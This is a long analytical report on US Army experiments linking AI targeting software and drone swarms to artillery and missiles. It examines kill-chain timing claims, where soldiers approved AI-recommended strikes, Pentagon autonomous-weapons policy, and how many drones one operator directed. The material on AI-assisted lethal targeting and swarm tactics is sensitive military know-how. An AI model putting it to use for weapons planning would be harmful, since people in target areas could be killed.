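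When the timing starts matters at least as much as when it ends. Gary Lambert, who led the analysis of the 2021 experiment, said at CSIS that the teams had concentrated on the process from satellite to weapon and had rather forgotten how hard it is to get a satellite to the right place, or how long they might have to wait for it to return. A satellite in low orbit takes about 90 minutes to circle the Earth, which turns beneath it meanwhile. Unless other satellites fill the gap, the wait is far longer than any delay in the table.

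A launched drone also needs time to reach its target. At 110 kilometres per hour, the average speed implied by its listed range of 440 kilometres and endurance of four hours, an ALTIUS-600 would take about 27 minutes to reach a suspected launcher 50 kilometres away. The 20 seconds can apply only if the drone is already close enough to see the target.

### What the saved time is worth

Moving targets are a strong reason to send the information faster. Suppose a truck drives off at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour) as soon as a drone reports it. It can travel 12 kilometres in 20 minutes, but only 200 metres in 20 seconds. If nobody has watched it in the meantime, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 450 square kilometres after 20 minutes, or about an eighth of a square kilometre after 20 seconds.

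Including the shell's flight time changes the comparison. The table below assumes a 90-second flight, which for a 40-kilometre shot means an average ground speed of about 440 metres per second. The last row also assumes that the crew needs 60 seconds to load and aim.

| Clock stops at | Old process | New process | Speed-up | Distance the truck covers in the new process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to fire | 20 minutes | 20 seconds | 60 times | 200 metres |
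| Impact, after a 90-second flight | 21.5 minutes | 110 seconds | About 12 times | 1.1 kilometres |
| Impact, with 60 seconds to load and aim | 22.5 minutes | 170 seconds | About 8 times | 1.7 kilometres |

The Army saves the same 19 minutes and 40 seconds in every row, but the ratio shrinks because software doesn't shorten the flight or the crew's work. "Sixty times faster" is therefore a fair description of how much faster the information moves, but it overstates how much faster the whole attack is.

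The 14-minute average from the National Training Center already includes the time until rounds reach the target, so it should be compared with 110 seconds, which also includes the flight. That gives an improvement of a little less than eightfold. Comparing it with 20 seconds, which leaves out the flight, would suggest a 42-fold improvement.

A faster order alone would not be enough to hit the moving truck. Even if the order took no time, the truck would travel 900 metres while the shell was in the air, so a shell that steers to fixed coordinates would miss. The gunners would need the truck to stop, or a weapon that someone could steer towards it during the flight.

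Faster orders help most against a target that stops for a while and then leaves, such as a rocket launcher. Major John Donaho, who worked on the 2024 capstone, said in American Legion's *Creating a ‘kill web’* that such a target might be there for only 10 or 20 minutes, which left no time for "15 telephone operators along the way". If a launcher stays for 10 minutes, the old process is far too slow, while the new one finishes with eight minutes to spare.

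A process that took three minutes would also catch that launcher. Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024) reports that some Russian crews in Ukraine can target a position within three minutes of spotting it, using reconnaissance drones and other tools but no advanced targeting network. This is also a best case, since it describes only some crews, but it suggests that much of the Army's 20 minutes came from its own procedures and that an army can remove a good part of the delay without software like FIRESTORM. Saving the last two or three minutes matters more when each side's artillery is trying to hit the other's, because the slower crew may not get to fire.

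### Which delays the software removed

At Yuma, software took over some of the relaying and retyping of a traditional call for fire. Murray had expected operators to need what soldiers call the swivel chair, in which someone reads data from one screen and types it into another system. Engineers connected some of those systems directly, which Murray told C4ISRNET the Army had not expected. Other steps still needed a person, including a soldier who added zeros to the satellite coordinates.

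FIRESTORM shortened two more steps. Its recommendation replaced some of the discussion about which weapon should fire, and its record of assignments replaced the phone call operators made to check that nobody else was attacking the same target. A phone call is slow partly because the other person has to be free to answer.

Other delays remained. A person still had to approve the recommendation, although the software showed it to them sooner. Operators sometimes sent a drone to check the target first. The gun crew still had to load and aim, and the shell took time to reach the target.

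None of the timings includes the further step of finding out whether the shell had worked. Colonel Toby Magsig, who directed the 2021 experiment, said at CSIS that the services had no common message format for reporting damage that year. Without one, he warned, an algorithm could keep using up ammunition on a target already destroyed. The teams proposed a new format to fix this.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the software. If each shell flies for 90 seconds, three single rounds to correct the aim delay the main attack by four and a half minutes. Accurate coordinates and a guided shell can remove that delay whichever program chooses the gun. Murray and Hagner do not break their 10 to 20 minutes into steps, so readers cannot tell whether that time includes correcting rounds.

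Some of the later gains came from changes to rules and working methods that did not require artificial intelligence. Alex Miller, a technology adviser to the Army's chief of staff, told Defense One that much of the 2024 improvement came from not over-classifying information. Soldiers could then send it straight to allies and other services instead of having a person handle the transfer. The Army also replaced some of its slides and dashboards with a shared task board, a method borrowed from software development.

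### Network quality and the number of relays

Army officials said the 20-second time depended on the quality of the network and the number of hops, or relays, that data passed through between the sensor and its destination, C4ISRNET reported. Headlines tended to omit this condition. Fox News reported a similar qualification from senior developers, who said the 20 seconds applied only "in some cases". Both reports compare a time near the slowest under the old process with one near the fastest under the new process.

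Each relay has to receive a message and send it on. If that took one second, as an illustration, a chain of six relays would use six of the 20 seconds. If one relay lost the message and waited 10 seconds before trying again, the wait would use half of the 20 seconds.

Relays may also have to translate messages between formats. Magsig said the services used 24 or 28 formats, and that every extra hop or translation made it harder to keep a target's location accurate enough to fire at. Delay adds to the error. A location that was accurate to within 10 metres when the drone measured it may be off by hundreds of metres if the target is moving and the report spends 30 seconds in the network.

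The published times are also for a single target. If 12 reports arrive together and an operator spends 10 seconds on each, the last report waits 110 seconds before the operator looks at it, so a 20-second process takes 130 seconds. A headquarters that expects many targets would do better to measure how many it can handle in a day. US Central Command has used that measure for a separate set of Pentagon data-sharing experiments. It told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours had risen tenfold, according to GAO's *Defense Command and Control*.

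### How good is the evidence?

The evidence for the cut from 20 minutes to 20 seconds is thin. The sources behind the first table do not give the number of trials, the median, the range of times or the failure rate. They also do not describe a controlled comparison in which the same soldiers attack the same kinds of targets with the old procedure and then with the new software. The Army does not appear to have published any of this.

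Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy acknowledged after the Yuma demonstration that the work was at an early stage. He explained that artificial intelligence improves with repetition, and told reporters that they "might have seen the fourth rep" and should come back after 400. He was speaking loosely, but four attempts would be far too few to show how long an attack normally takes.

The missing failure rate matters because a failed run in combat still causes delay. Suppose the network delivers the order in 20 seconds in eight of ten attacks, but fails in the other two, and the soldiers fall back on a 20-minute call for fire. The median time is still 20 seconds, but the average is 256 seconds, or more than four minutes. A battery commander would be right to plan around the average, even though an official could truthfully quote the median.

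In *Lessons learned*, Roque reports multiple misfires during the 23 September demonstration. In one, the glide munition missed after a Gray Eagle lost its network connection. In another, a shell from the long-barrelled cannon landed right next to its target but failed to explode. If the clock stops at the order, both attacks can count as fast successes, because the order went out before anything went wrong.

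The baselines also have problems. At the National Training Center, soldiers report on an opposing force that is trying to beat them. At Yuma, engineers rewrote the software every night and the teams rehearsed their attacks for weeks, so preparation would account for part of any difference in time. To separate the effect of preparation from that of the new method, the Army could have had one group of soldiers alternate between the old and new methods against targets they had not seen before, and timed every attempt through to impact.

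The Army may well have the data for a better answer. Lambert's team for the 2021 experiment had more than 300 observers and analysts, who used system logs and notes on how soldiers handled the equipment. (The Congressional Research Service counts 900 data collectors, perhaps because it includes people outside that team.) Lambert described a store of results that would let analysts compare one year with the next. Magsig said commanders received the findings at the secret and top secret levels. The Army has sensible reasons to keep the exact times from an enemy, but the secrecy means the public has only officials' best numbers and no way to check them.

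### Timings from later exercises

The Army claimed a bigger reduction for Capstone 4, in 2024, but gave less detail. Miller and Coffman told reporters that the Army had become faster since 2020 but would not say by how much, for fear of revealing too much to adversaries. Miller did say that the time from a sensor to someone who could attack the target had at times fallen by "two orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100.

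The meaning of Miller's hundredfold speedup depends on what he was comparing. In the American Legion account, the baseline is work that had taken people minutes. A hundredth of 20 minutes is 12 seconds, slightly faster than the 20 seconds claimed in 2020. Defense One reports the same factor as an improvement since the first Project Convergence. A hundredth of 20 seconds is a fifth of a second, too short for anyone to read a message, so on that reading the claim can only be about machines passing data to each other.

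The American Legion also describes a Marine Corps F-35 that found a target and passed it through an Air Force command post to an Army battery, which hit it with a missile "all in seconds". It gives neither the distance nor the number of seconds.

Moving data between systems was still causing trouble by Capstone 5, in 2025. An official quoted in NTSA's *Army experiment brings military closer to joint all-domain command, control goal* complained about having to pull data out of one box, translate it, use it, and translate it again to put it back. This sounds much like the swivel chair that engineers had partly eliminated at Yuma five years earlier. The Army had asked companies for a new design that would keep the data in one place.

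The nearest thing to a side-by-side test took place outside Project Convergence. In September 2025, a howitzer crew from the 4th Infantry Division compared new fire-control software with AFATDS, the older system the Army had used at Yuma. *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (Army Times, 2025) reports that Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said the new software could drastically shorten the kill chain. The gun was ready to fire before the soldiers had finished digging it in, so faster software would not have saved the crew any more time on that occasion.

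The same division took the new command network to Capstone 6 in July 2026. *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* (Lee, 2026) quotes an officer who said the exercise let the Army evaluate how quickly data moved across the network, but the article gives no times. Ballew describes two launched drones finding a target for a third, which struck it, but does not say how long that took. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that more than 100 assessors recorded results, but it also gives no timings.

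Army testers had already written detailed evaluations of the network after earlier trials. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) summarises one from January and February 2026, which found the communications links resilient and effective, though "not stressed to the fullest capacity". At Capstone 6, the officer in charge of the simulations hoped to have a better model of jamming and other non-explosive attacks by the next experiment. The 20 seconds always depended on a good network, so a time measured during a serious attempt to disrupt it would be more useful than another record set without interference.

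## At which step did a soldier approve the shot?

In the 40-kilometre cannon shot of September 2020, operators approved FIRESTORM's recommendation before the order went to the gun. In the Hellfire shot that closed the campaign, a soldier on the ground took control of a missile on a Gray Eagle and fired it. Officials and reporters gave much less detail about the surrounding decisions, such as who judged the target lawful and who had the authority to order the attack.

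### The cannon shot, step by step

The table follows the cannon shot through the six steps of the kill chain. "In general" marks places where an official described how the whole experiment worked, not this shot in particular.

| Step | What software did | What a person did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Prometheus searched satellite images for likely targets | Not reported | C4ISRNET |
| Fix | Prometheus supplied a location, which appeared on the Tactical Assault Kit's map | A soldier edited the coordinates so that the artillery's fire-control system would accept them | C4ISRNET on the software, Breaking Defense on the soldier |
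| Track | Not reported | Operators sent a drone to check the target in some engagements, though apparently not in this one | C4ISRNET |
| Target | FIRESTORM recommended the cannon | In general, a person agreed to shoot at the target; for this shot, operators approved the cannon | C4ISRNET, quoting Coffman on the target |
| Engage | The network carried the order to the gun | In general, a person approved the order before it went to the guns | Murray, in Breaking Defense |
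| Assess | Not reported | Not reported | None |

According to C4ISRNET, the clicks that accepted a recommendation also sent orders to soldiers or weapons. A soldier may therefore have accepted the recommended cannon and ordered it to fire in a single act, even though these are different steps of the kill chain.

Murray said of recognition software that "the trigger pull is up to that kid behind the cannon". He had just been talking about tank gunners, who identify vehicles through a sight, so the remark fits the armoured-truck gunners at Yuma better than the long-range howitzer crew. The truck gunners could see the target and decline to fire. The howitzer crew, 40 kilometres away, could refuse a plainly wrong order, for example if the coordinates fell on friendly troops, but had to trust someone else's judgment that the object was a missile launcher.

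### Four decisions that one click can cover

"Human in the loop" can refer to a person who makes any of four decisions:

- confirming the target, which means judging that the object is what the software has labelled it and that the law of war allows an attack
- choosing the weapon
- authorising fire, which means ordering the attack with the authority to do so
- pulling the trigger, or pressing the button that does the same job.

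Suppose a screen shows a rocket launcher beside a farmhouse and recommends the cannon. The soldier might be sure that it is a launcher but prefer a missile with a smaller warhead, or accept the cannon but want to wait until a car has passed. If the screen offers only "accept" and "reject", clicking "accept" confirms the target, chooses the weapon and authorises fire all at once. Anyone reading the computer's log later could see that a person had approved the attack, but not which of the three decisions that person had thought about.

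The next table applies these distinctions to three kinds of shot at Yuma.

| Decision | Cannon shot at 40 km | Closing Hellfire shot | Guns on the armoured trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the target | A person, if Coffman's general account applies | Not reported | The gunner looked through the sight |
| Choose the weapon | Operators approved FIRESTORM's choice | Not reported | Not reported |
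| Authorise fire | A person, if Murray's general account applies | Not reported | Not reported |
| Pull the trigger | Presumably the gun crew | The soldier on the ground | The gunner |

The trigger pull is better documented for the Hellfire shot than for any other, but the decisions leading up to it are the least documented. Defense News reports that the arrangement saved time because the pilot did not have to locate the target, aim and fire. Some of that work passed to the soldier, and some may have passed to software. Nobody explained how the soldier learned where the target was, or whether the soldier needed a commander's clearance to fire.

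In another attack at Yuma, a Gray Eagle that Rugen's team called a "munitions mule" stayed outside the range of enemy weapons and released a munition that carried its own sensor. A second aircraft then took control of the munition. In such an attack, the person who releases the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, and the person who steers it makes the most important decision about the target. The China Lake test had already shown that a second operator could change the target after launch.

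Software plotted an aircraft's or vehicle's route towards a target, and Rugen told Defense News that "keeping the aviator out of it" was the ingenious part. His remark was about route planning and does not show that the Army had removed people from the shot, because a pilot who does not have to plan the route can still decide whether to fire at the end of it.

### What the public accounts leave open

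None of these accounts includes the approver's rank. C4ISRNET refers to "operators", and Coffman and Murray refer to a human. In a traditional call for fire, the commander sets the criteria for an attack in advance, and a fairly junior soldier can then apply them. The same may have happened at Yuma, in which case the operator's click applied a decision that someone more senior had already made, and the approval was only as sound as those criteria. The click mattered much more if the operator was deciding without preset criteria.

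It is also unclear what the approver looked at. C4ISRNET reports that users of the Tactical Assault Kit could open images and live video from its map when they needed them. A soldier could open the satellite picture to check whether Prometheus had found a launcher or a lorry. One who saw only the map could check that the target was in a sensible place and would have to trust the label, but would still count as a human in the loop.

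Nobody published how long approval took, but the reporting gives an upper limit for the 40-kilometre shot. The whole process, from identifying the target to sending the order, took less time than the shell's flight. If the shell flew for about 90 seconds, approval took less than that, and the soldier may have spent part of the time on other tasks, such as editing coordinates.

The accounts do not mention any operator refusing a recommendation. The recommendations may have been good, operators may have accepted whatever appeared, or reporters may never have heard about the refusals. The demonstrations could not easily show which explanation was right, because the Army had put the mock targets in the desert itself and operators had little reason to expect a civilian vehicle among them. Operators did sometimes send a drone to check what Prometheus had found, so they did not always treat its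 output as final. A stronger test would have included false targets and counted how many the operators rejected.

Murray recalled in Breaking Defense that a military lawyer always had a say when commanders in Afghanistan planned attacks around a map, and warned that future commanders would rarely have time for such discussions. Murray did not explain whether a lawyer had any part in the shots at Yuma. A lawyer could have reviewed the criteria beforehand without slowing the attack, but that would not help with a target that the criteria did not account for.

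### How three officials described the human role

Coffman gave the earliest account to reporters at Yuma, who asked how the Army was applying the ethical principles for artificial intelligence that the Pentagon had adopted that February. He replied that the technology to remove the human existed, but the Army would not use it for life-and-death decisions. The software had located enemy targets, he said, and "a human then said, Yes, we want to shoot at that target." He described a human approving the target but did not mention approval of the weapon or the order to fire.

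At a 2021 conference on the law of war, Murray placed the approval later in the sequence. Murray said a person had always approved the computer-generated order before it could go to the guns.

These accounts are compatible, but they allow for two arrangements. One person may have approved both the target and the order with a single click. Or one person may have approved the target and another the order, which would give the second person a chance to catch the first one's mistake. A second check would also take time, and Murray put the whole process at "tens of seconds".

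Murray's general rule was looser than this description of Yuma. For a lethal attack on people, Murray said, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process". A commander who set the criteria beforehand would satisfy this rule, even if nobody approved each shot. Murray also limited the rule to human targets and questioned whether a person needed to approve each shot at a swarm of incoming drones.

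Magsig, who directed the 2021 experiment, used a different label at the CSIS discussion in early 2022, saying that even with automated recognition "there still has to be a human on the loop". Magsig was probably using the phrase loosely. Strictly, it means that a weapon can fire unless somebody stops it, but Magsig immediately added that Pentagon policy required a human decision-maker for lethal force, and described the pictures commanders needed before they could decide to use lethal weapons. A commander who must decide before the weapon fires is in the loop, so the remark is weak evidence that the Army had relaxed its practice since 2020.

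Magsig wanted machines to find, fix, target and track, and then to pass on the data. In the 2020 cannon shot, people came in at the target step, when they agreed to the attack and approved the weapon. If machines handled that step in 2021, a commander may have approved only a finished plan. But Magsig was describing a general aim, and the officials at CSIS did not trace any single shot from recommendation to approval.

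The 2021 experiment also made it harder to decide who should approve a shot. In one scenario, sensors in space found targets for a special operations team, and the weapon came from a platform that would not normally support such a team. Magsig gave the Navy's Tomahawk missile as an example. The ground team, the sensor's owner and the ship's crew could then all answer to different commanders.

Murray and Hagner anticipated this problem after the 2020 experiment. The Army had gone to Yuma hoping to connect "any sensor, any shooter, and any C2 node" (a C2 node is a headquarters that commands and controls forces), but it came away wanting "the right C2 node". Once the network can send a target to every headquarters, someone has to decide which one may order the attack. FIRESTORM could recommend a weapon, but Murray and Hagner do not explain how anyone would choose the headquarters.

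### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Murray and Magsig both described a human decision as Pentagon policy, but the written policy is less strict. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* examined the version in force during both experiments. It found no requirement for a human in the loop and noted that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy.

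The Army can set itself a stricter rule than the Pentagon's, and Murray and Hagner wrote that it "is Army policy" for a person always to make the decision. The only source they cite for that sentence is *Army of None*, a 2018 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, not an Army regulation. They may have cited it for another part of the sentence, which mentions the concerns of policy experts.

The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The updated text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not specify how much is appropriate. A person could exercise that judgment by approving each shot, or by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets.

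The directive distinguishes weapons mainly by whether an operator selects the targets. In a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator must select the individual targets or specific groups, but software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon in. Of the four decisions, the definition therefore reserves only the choice of target for a person. By this test, Coffman's "yes" to the target matters more than Murray's approval of the order.

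The choice also has to be specific. A soldier selects a target by approving an attack on the BM-30 rocket launcher at a particular map reference. Approving attacks on any BM-30 in the valley names a type of vehicle, which the directive expressly excludes from its definition of a specific target group. If the software then picked out the launchers and fired at them, the system would be autonomous, even though a soldier had approved the attacks.

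The Pentagon allows autonomous weapons but generally requires three senior officials to approve them before formal development and three to approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some defensive weapons that a person supervises, such as guns that protect a base from incoming missiles.

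An experiment like Project Convergence would not by itself require the review, at least under the 2023 text. The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", and formal development usually begins after prototype trials. The Army could therefore have tested an autonomous weapon at Yuma without the three officials' approval, though the general rule about human judgment also covers testing. The Army seems to have used a human approver in 2020 by choice rather than because the review process required it.

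The directive may not have covered these shots. It excludes unguided munitions and those that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided weapons. Most types of Hellfire home in on a laser spot, so the closing shot may have been excluded. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which may include FIRESTORM because it is neither an aircraft nor a munition.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that targeting software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it can select and engage targets. The cannon shot supports that argument. If the Army removed the operators' click and let FIRESTORM send Prometheus's targets straight to the gun, the cannon and shell would be the same, but no person would have selected the target. An official who examined only the cannon and shell would miss the change.

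A drawback of the proposal is that it would cover any software agent whose actions can lead to destruction. That might include Prometheus, which only flagged possible targets, so the Pentagon would have to decide how far back along the chain its reviews should go. The same paper still urges the military to begin experimenting with autonomy now.

### Changes to US policy in 2026

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart, ethical principles and a working group to help officials through the process, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. A larger change may follow, because on 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

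In July, Just Security still described the update as pending. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met it. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version outsiders can check.

The memorandum calls for systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It does not order the Pentagon to have a person approve each shot beforehand. A human on the loop could meet its standard by watching the system and stopping it when something went wrong. For artillery, the difference between approving a shot and monitoring the system is large, because a soldier who notices a mistake after the gun has fired usually cannot stop the shell.

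According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a bill before the Senate would spell out in more detail what "appropriate levels of human judgment" involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. A system with a human on the loop could meet these conditions too. The bill would also require records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target. Such records from Yuma would show what Prometheus and FIRESTORM had presented to the operators, but not how carefully anyone had looked at it.

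Developers may also not follow a written rule. The directive requires weapons that use artificial intelligence to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials from 10 military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four of the officials reported that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The tenets are guidance, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered only 10 of more than 300 projects. But the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

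## How many drones could one operator direct?

The best-supported figure is seven drones per operator, which the Army reported after EDGE22, its spring 2022 aviation experiment. Press reports of one operator and 28 drones combine four waves of up to seven, and none shows that one person directed all four waves at once.

### Four waves over Dugway

The full event ran from 25 April to 13 May 2022 at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Its scenario was a river crossing in Europe (Tolson, 2022, *Interoperability key to successful EDGE22, future conflicts*). Helicopters would land troops behind enemy lines, and small drones would go first to find the defences around the landing zone.

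Rugen's aviation team had hoped to launch up to 30 drones, a mix of ALTIUS-600s and Raytheon's tube-launched Coyotes, according to The War Zone's *Army To Test Its Biggest Interactive Drone Swarm Ever Over Utah* (2022). The War Zone's *28-Drone Swarm Just Led The Way For A Simulated Air Assault Mission* (2022) later reported that the drones flew in four waves of seven and were all ALTIUS-600s. Soldiers launched them from aircraft and from ground vehicles that stood in for helicopters. Engineers fitted several launch tubes to one truck because each wave needed so many drones.

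In Tolson's account, the first wave scouts ahead, detects possible threats and reports them. The second adds more drones to overwhelm the defences. For example, a launcher with only a few missiles ready has to let some drones pass. The third wave attacks targets or helps distant artillery and missiles hit them, and the fourth checks the damage.

In the Army's shorthand for the tactic, "stimulate, hunt, kill and assess", provoking the defenders comes first. A drone's receiver can't detect a radar that is switched off, so drones that look like an attack can help the search by making the defenders switch it on. Jeffrey Langhout, who directed the Army's Aviation and Missile Center, described a shorter cycle to Breaking Defense (2022), in which one wave looked, the next struck and another checked whether more strikes were needed. The Army may have tried more than one sequence during the 19 days.

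Each wave's data went through a mesh network to a crewed Black Hawk, to troops on the ground and to the waves behind. Suppose the first wave locates a radar and a missile launcher. The second can then fly where it will keep the radar crew busy, the third can go straight to the launcher, and the fourth has a list of places to inspect. It is unclear from the public accounts whether a scout's report went directly into a later drone's flight plan or a person chose the targets first.

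Rugen thought some people overlooked the need for the final check. A commander about to send helicopters full of soldiers through a gap in the defences needs to know that the gap exists. If the fourth wave finds a launcher still working, the commander can order another strike before sending them.

### From bee swarm to wolf pack

In 2021 the Army tried what it called a bee swarm, a mass of drones that all had the same task. The drones ran short of radio capacity and overwhelmed the software that coordinated them, according to FLYING's *Army Drone Test Evolves from ‘Bee Swarms’ to ‘Wolf Packs’* (2022).

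A large group is hard to coordinate because the number of pairs of drones grows faster than the number of drones. If every drone exchanges data with every other, a group of 28 has 378 pairs, while four separate groups of seven have 84 in total. A real mesh network does not need a direct exchange between every pair, but smaller groups still reduce the traffic and leave the software with fewer combinations to consider.

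Rugen described the drone wolf pack in Army Times (2022) as a hierarchy in which an "alpha" runs the pack, each member has its own duty, and another takes over if one is lost. For example, a lead drone might divide a valley into six strips and assign one to each of the other six drones. If a missile brought down the drone in the third strip, the lead could widen the strips on either side to cover it.

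Another drone could not always replace a lost one. If the lost drone carried the pack's only jammer, another could fly its route but not jam. Losing the lead would be worse, because another drone would need an up-to-date copy of the plan and a rule for taking over. Rugen did not explain how the software would handle that.

Rugen made these remarks before the event and presented the filling of gaps as something the Army still had to work out. None of the later accounts reports that a drone dropped out at Dugway and another took its place. There is good evidence that different waves had different tasks, but the lead drone and the replacements appear only in Rugen's description of the plan.

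### What was left for the operator

In early 2020, an operator could fly an ALTIUS with a handheld remote or program it to go to a chosen point, according to *CCDC Aviation, Missile Center highlights forward-launched UAS technology*. For EDGE22, Rugen promised drones that would search an area cooperatively, locate targets and navigate without GPS. Cooperative search was missing from accounts of the six-drone flights later in 2020. Other behaviours were classified.

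The drone's maker announced afterwards that several ALTIUS drones had worked together at the same time to detect, identify, locate and report targets, according to Mönch's *Largest Swarm To Date Shows Advanced Collaborative Behaviours*. Working together can locate targets more accurately as well as save time. One drone's receiver may show only the direction a radar signal comes from, but two drones in different places can locate the radar by finding where those directions cross. The maker did not say whether the drones did this, or whether one drone's discovery changed another's search.

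Nick Alley, the maker's chief executive, gave the most concrete description of group control when he told Inside Unmanned Systems about flying four ALTIUS drones in formation at EDGE22. He moved them from one diagonal line to another and then into a V. The company's engineers had taken the algorithms from first sketch to flight test in about two and a half weeks. With software like this, an operator doesn't have to steer each drone separately. But keeping formation is much simpler than searching for a hidden launcher, and Alley knew the system far better than a newly trained soldier would.

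Army officials said the operator assigned the swarm its tasks and controlled it after launch. They did not describe what was on the operator's screen, how often the operator had to step in, or who approved the third wave's attacks.

Those attacks were simulated. A Black Hawk did fire a live Hellfire missile at the event, but in a separate test of a new launcher. EDGE22 therefore did not test whether one person could approve many real attacks, which may be the hardest part of directing an armed swarm. Before the event, Rugen had told The War Zone that "our enemies fire on detect. We fire on identify." If a person has to make or check each identification, seven drones that find seven targets create seven identifications to handle, however well the drones fly themselves.

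A smaller demonstration the next year gives a clearer division of labour. At EDGE23, one soldier used Anduril's Lattice software to direct three ALTIUS-600s and a larger Textron drone called Aerosonde, according to Macey (2023), in *Anduril Demonstrates Lattice for Mission Autonomy at US Army EDGE23 Exercise*. The steps were as follows:

1. The soldier planned the mission with the software.
2. The software sent one ALTIUS ahead as a decoy while the Aerosonde searched for radar signals from a distance.
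3. When the Aerosonde detected signals, the software sent out a scouting ALTIUS and an armed one to find the exact position.
4. Once the missile site had been identified, the soldier marked it as hostile and authorised the strike.
5. The software sent the scout to check the damage.

In this demonstration, the soldier confirmed the target and authorised only one strike, while the software decided which drone went where. A Black Hawk pilot later took over the scout, so the soldier did not have to direct all four drones for the whole mission. Defense Daily also covered the demonstration but attributed its details to Anduril, so the two reports are not independent evidence that it went as described.

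### Seven drones or 28?

The number depends on what each writer means by a swarm. Popular Science's *The Army is testing out ‘wolfpacks’ of swarming drones* counts each wave as a separate swarm, while The War Zone counts all four waves as one.

| Account | Number of drones | Who directed them |
|---|---|---|
| Tolson, for the Army | At most seven in one swarm | One pilot on the ground |
| Popular Science | Four swarms of up to seven | One person could do the work of seven pilots |
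| The War Zone | 28, in four waves of seven | One operator |
| FLYING | Four waves of seven | Not stated |
| Mönch | "Multiple" | Not stated |

Tolson called this the largest swarm of air-launched effects to date and gave its maximum size as seven. If one person had directed 28 drones as a single group, the Army could have announced a much larger record. The record was only for this kind of drone, since the Army had already flown 40 quadcopters together at the National Training Center. Seven was only one more than Rugen's team had flown at once in 2020, so the main advance at EDGE22 was in how the drones were controlled.

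Even the total of 28 may be too high. Tolson described the waves as "maxing out at seven", so some may have been smaller. When The War Zone asked about problems, the aviation team's spokesperson replied that adjustments had allowed the Army to "eventually launch and execute a seven-ship wave". That sounds as though even one full wave had been difficult to launch.

Tolson wrote that a single pilot carried out "the swarms' tasks", in the plural, so one person may still have run all four waves. But an operator who runs the waves in turn can stop attending to the scouts before the strike begins, while one who directs all 28 drones together has to keep track of the scouts, the attackers and the drones checking the damage at the same time.

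All 28 drones could have been in the air together. Alley's team launched its four drones 10 to 15 seconds apart. At that pace, 28 launches would take four and a half to seven minutes, and an ALTIUS-600 can fly for about four hours. But the first wave could also have landed, been handed to another operator or continued on its last instructions while the first operator directed the next wave. A log of launches, landings and commands would show how many drones the operator directed at once, but the Army does not appear to have published one.

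The operator's location also matters. The War Zone reported that the aircraft standing in for the FARA scout helicopter, sometimes a Black Hawk and sometimes a Gray Eagle, controlled the swarm. A Gray Eagle is uncrewed, so in those runs the operator must have been elsewhere. According to Tolson, the pilot was on the ground. Someone at a ground station can give the drones full attention, whereas a helicopter crew also has to avoid hills, watch for missiles and talk on the radio. If one person on the ground can direct seven drones, the limit could be lower for a crew in flight.

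### Did one person replace three or four?

The Aviation and Missile Center said that one operator had controlled the drones and that the same work would have taken three or four people a year earlier. It credited the software with greatly reducing the operator's workload.

The comparison makes more sense for seven drones than for 28. Under the old arrangement in 2021, each person would have handled about two drones if there were seven, but seven to nine if there were 28, at least as many as the 2022 maximum for a single swarm. A Black Hawk had launched and controlled two ALTIUS drones at Project Convergence that autumn, which also fits the lower number.

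Three or four people may still be too high a baseline. Alley told Inside Unmanned Systems that one operator had directed four ALTIUS-600s launched from a Black Hawk before the company designed its larger ALTIUS-700, which it announced in 2021. *New Army technology enables simultaneous multiple drone control* (Osborn, 2017) reports that an Army official described an interface called SCORCH that let one operator control up to three drones. The number of people needed depends heavily on what the drones have to do, and the mission at EDGE22 was more complicated, so the earlier figures do not disprove the Army's claim.

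No published workload measurement supports the claim. The Aviation and Missile Center estimated how many people the work "would have required" but did not report a trial in which a team of three or four did the same mission. Such a trial could have compared missed targets, delays in answering alerts and operator fatigue. Forty-five evaluators collected data at EDGE22, and FLYING reported that results were due later that summer, but the Army does not appear to have published any on workload.

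The number of drones one operator can direct depends on how long each can be left alone. Suppose each needs 20 seconds of attention and can then work unaided for two minutes. One person can manage seven, because dealing with the other six takes exactly two minutes. To manage 28, each drone would have to work alone for nine minutes. Better software can lengthen that time, but if the operator takes a full minute to check one doubtful target, every other drone has to wait.

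Research outside the launched-effects programme suggests that seven is not a general human limit. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) examined whether supervising that many robots would overload one person. They studied a mixed group of drones and ground robots in field exercises at Army urban training sites, part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their answer is in the title of a later summary, Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. But supervising robots around a mock town is a different job from directing scout and attack drones from a helicopter, so the Army cannot assume the same number applies.

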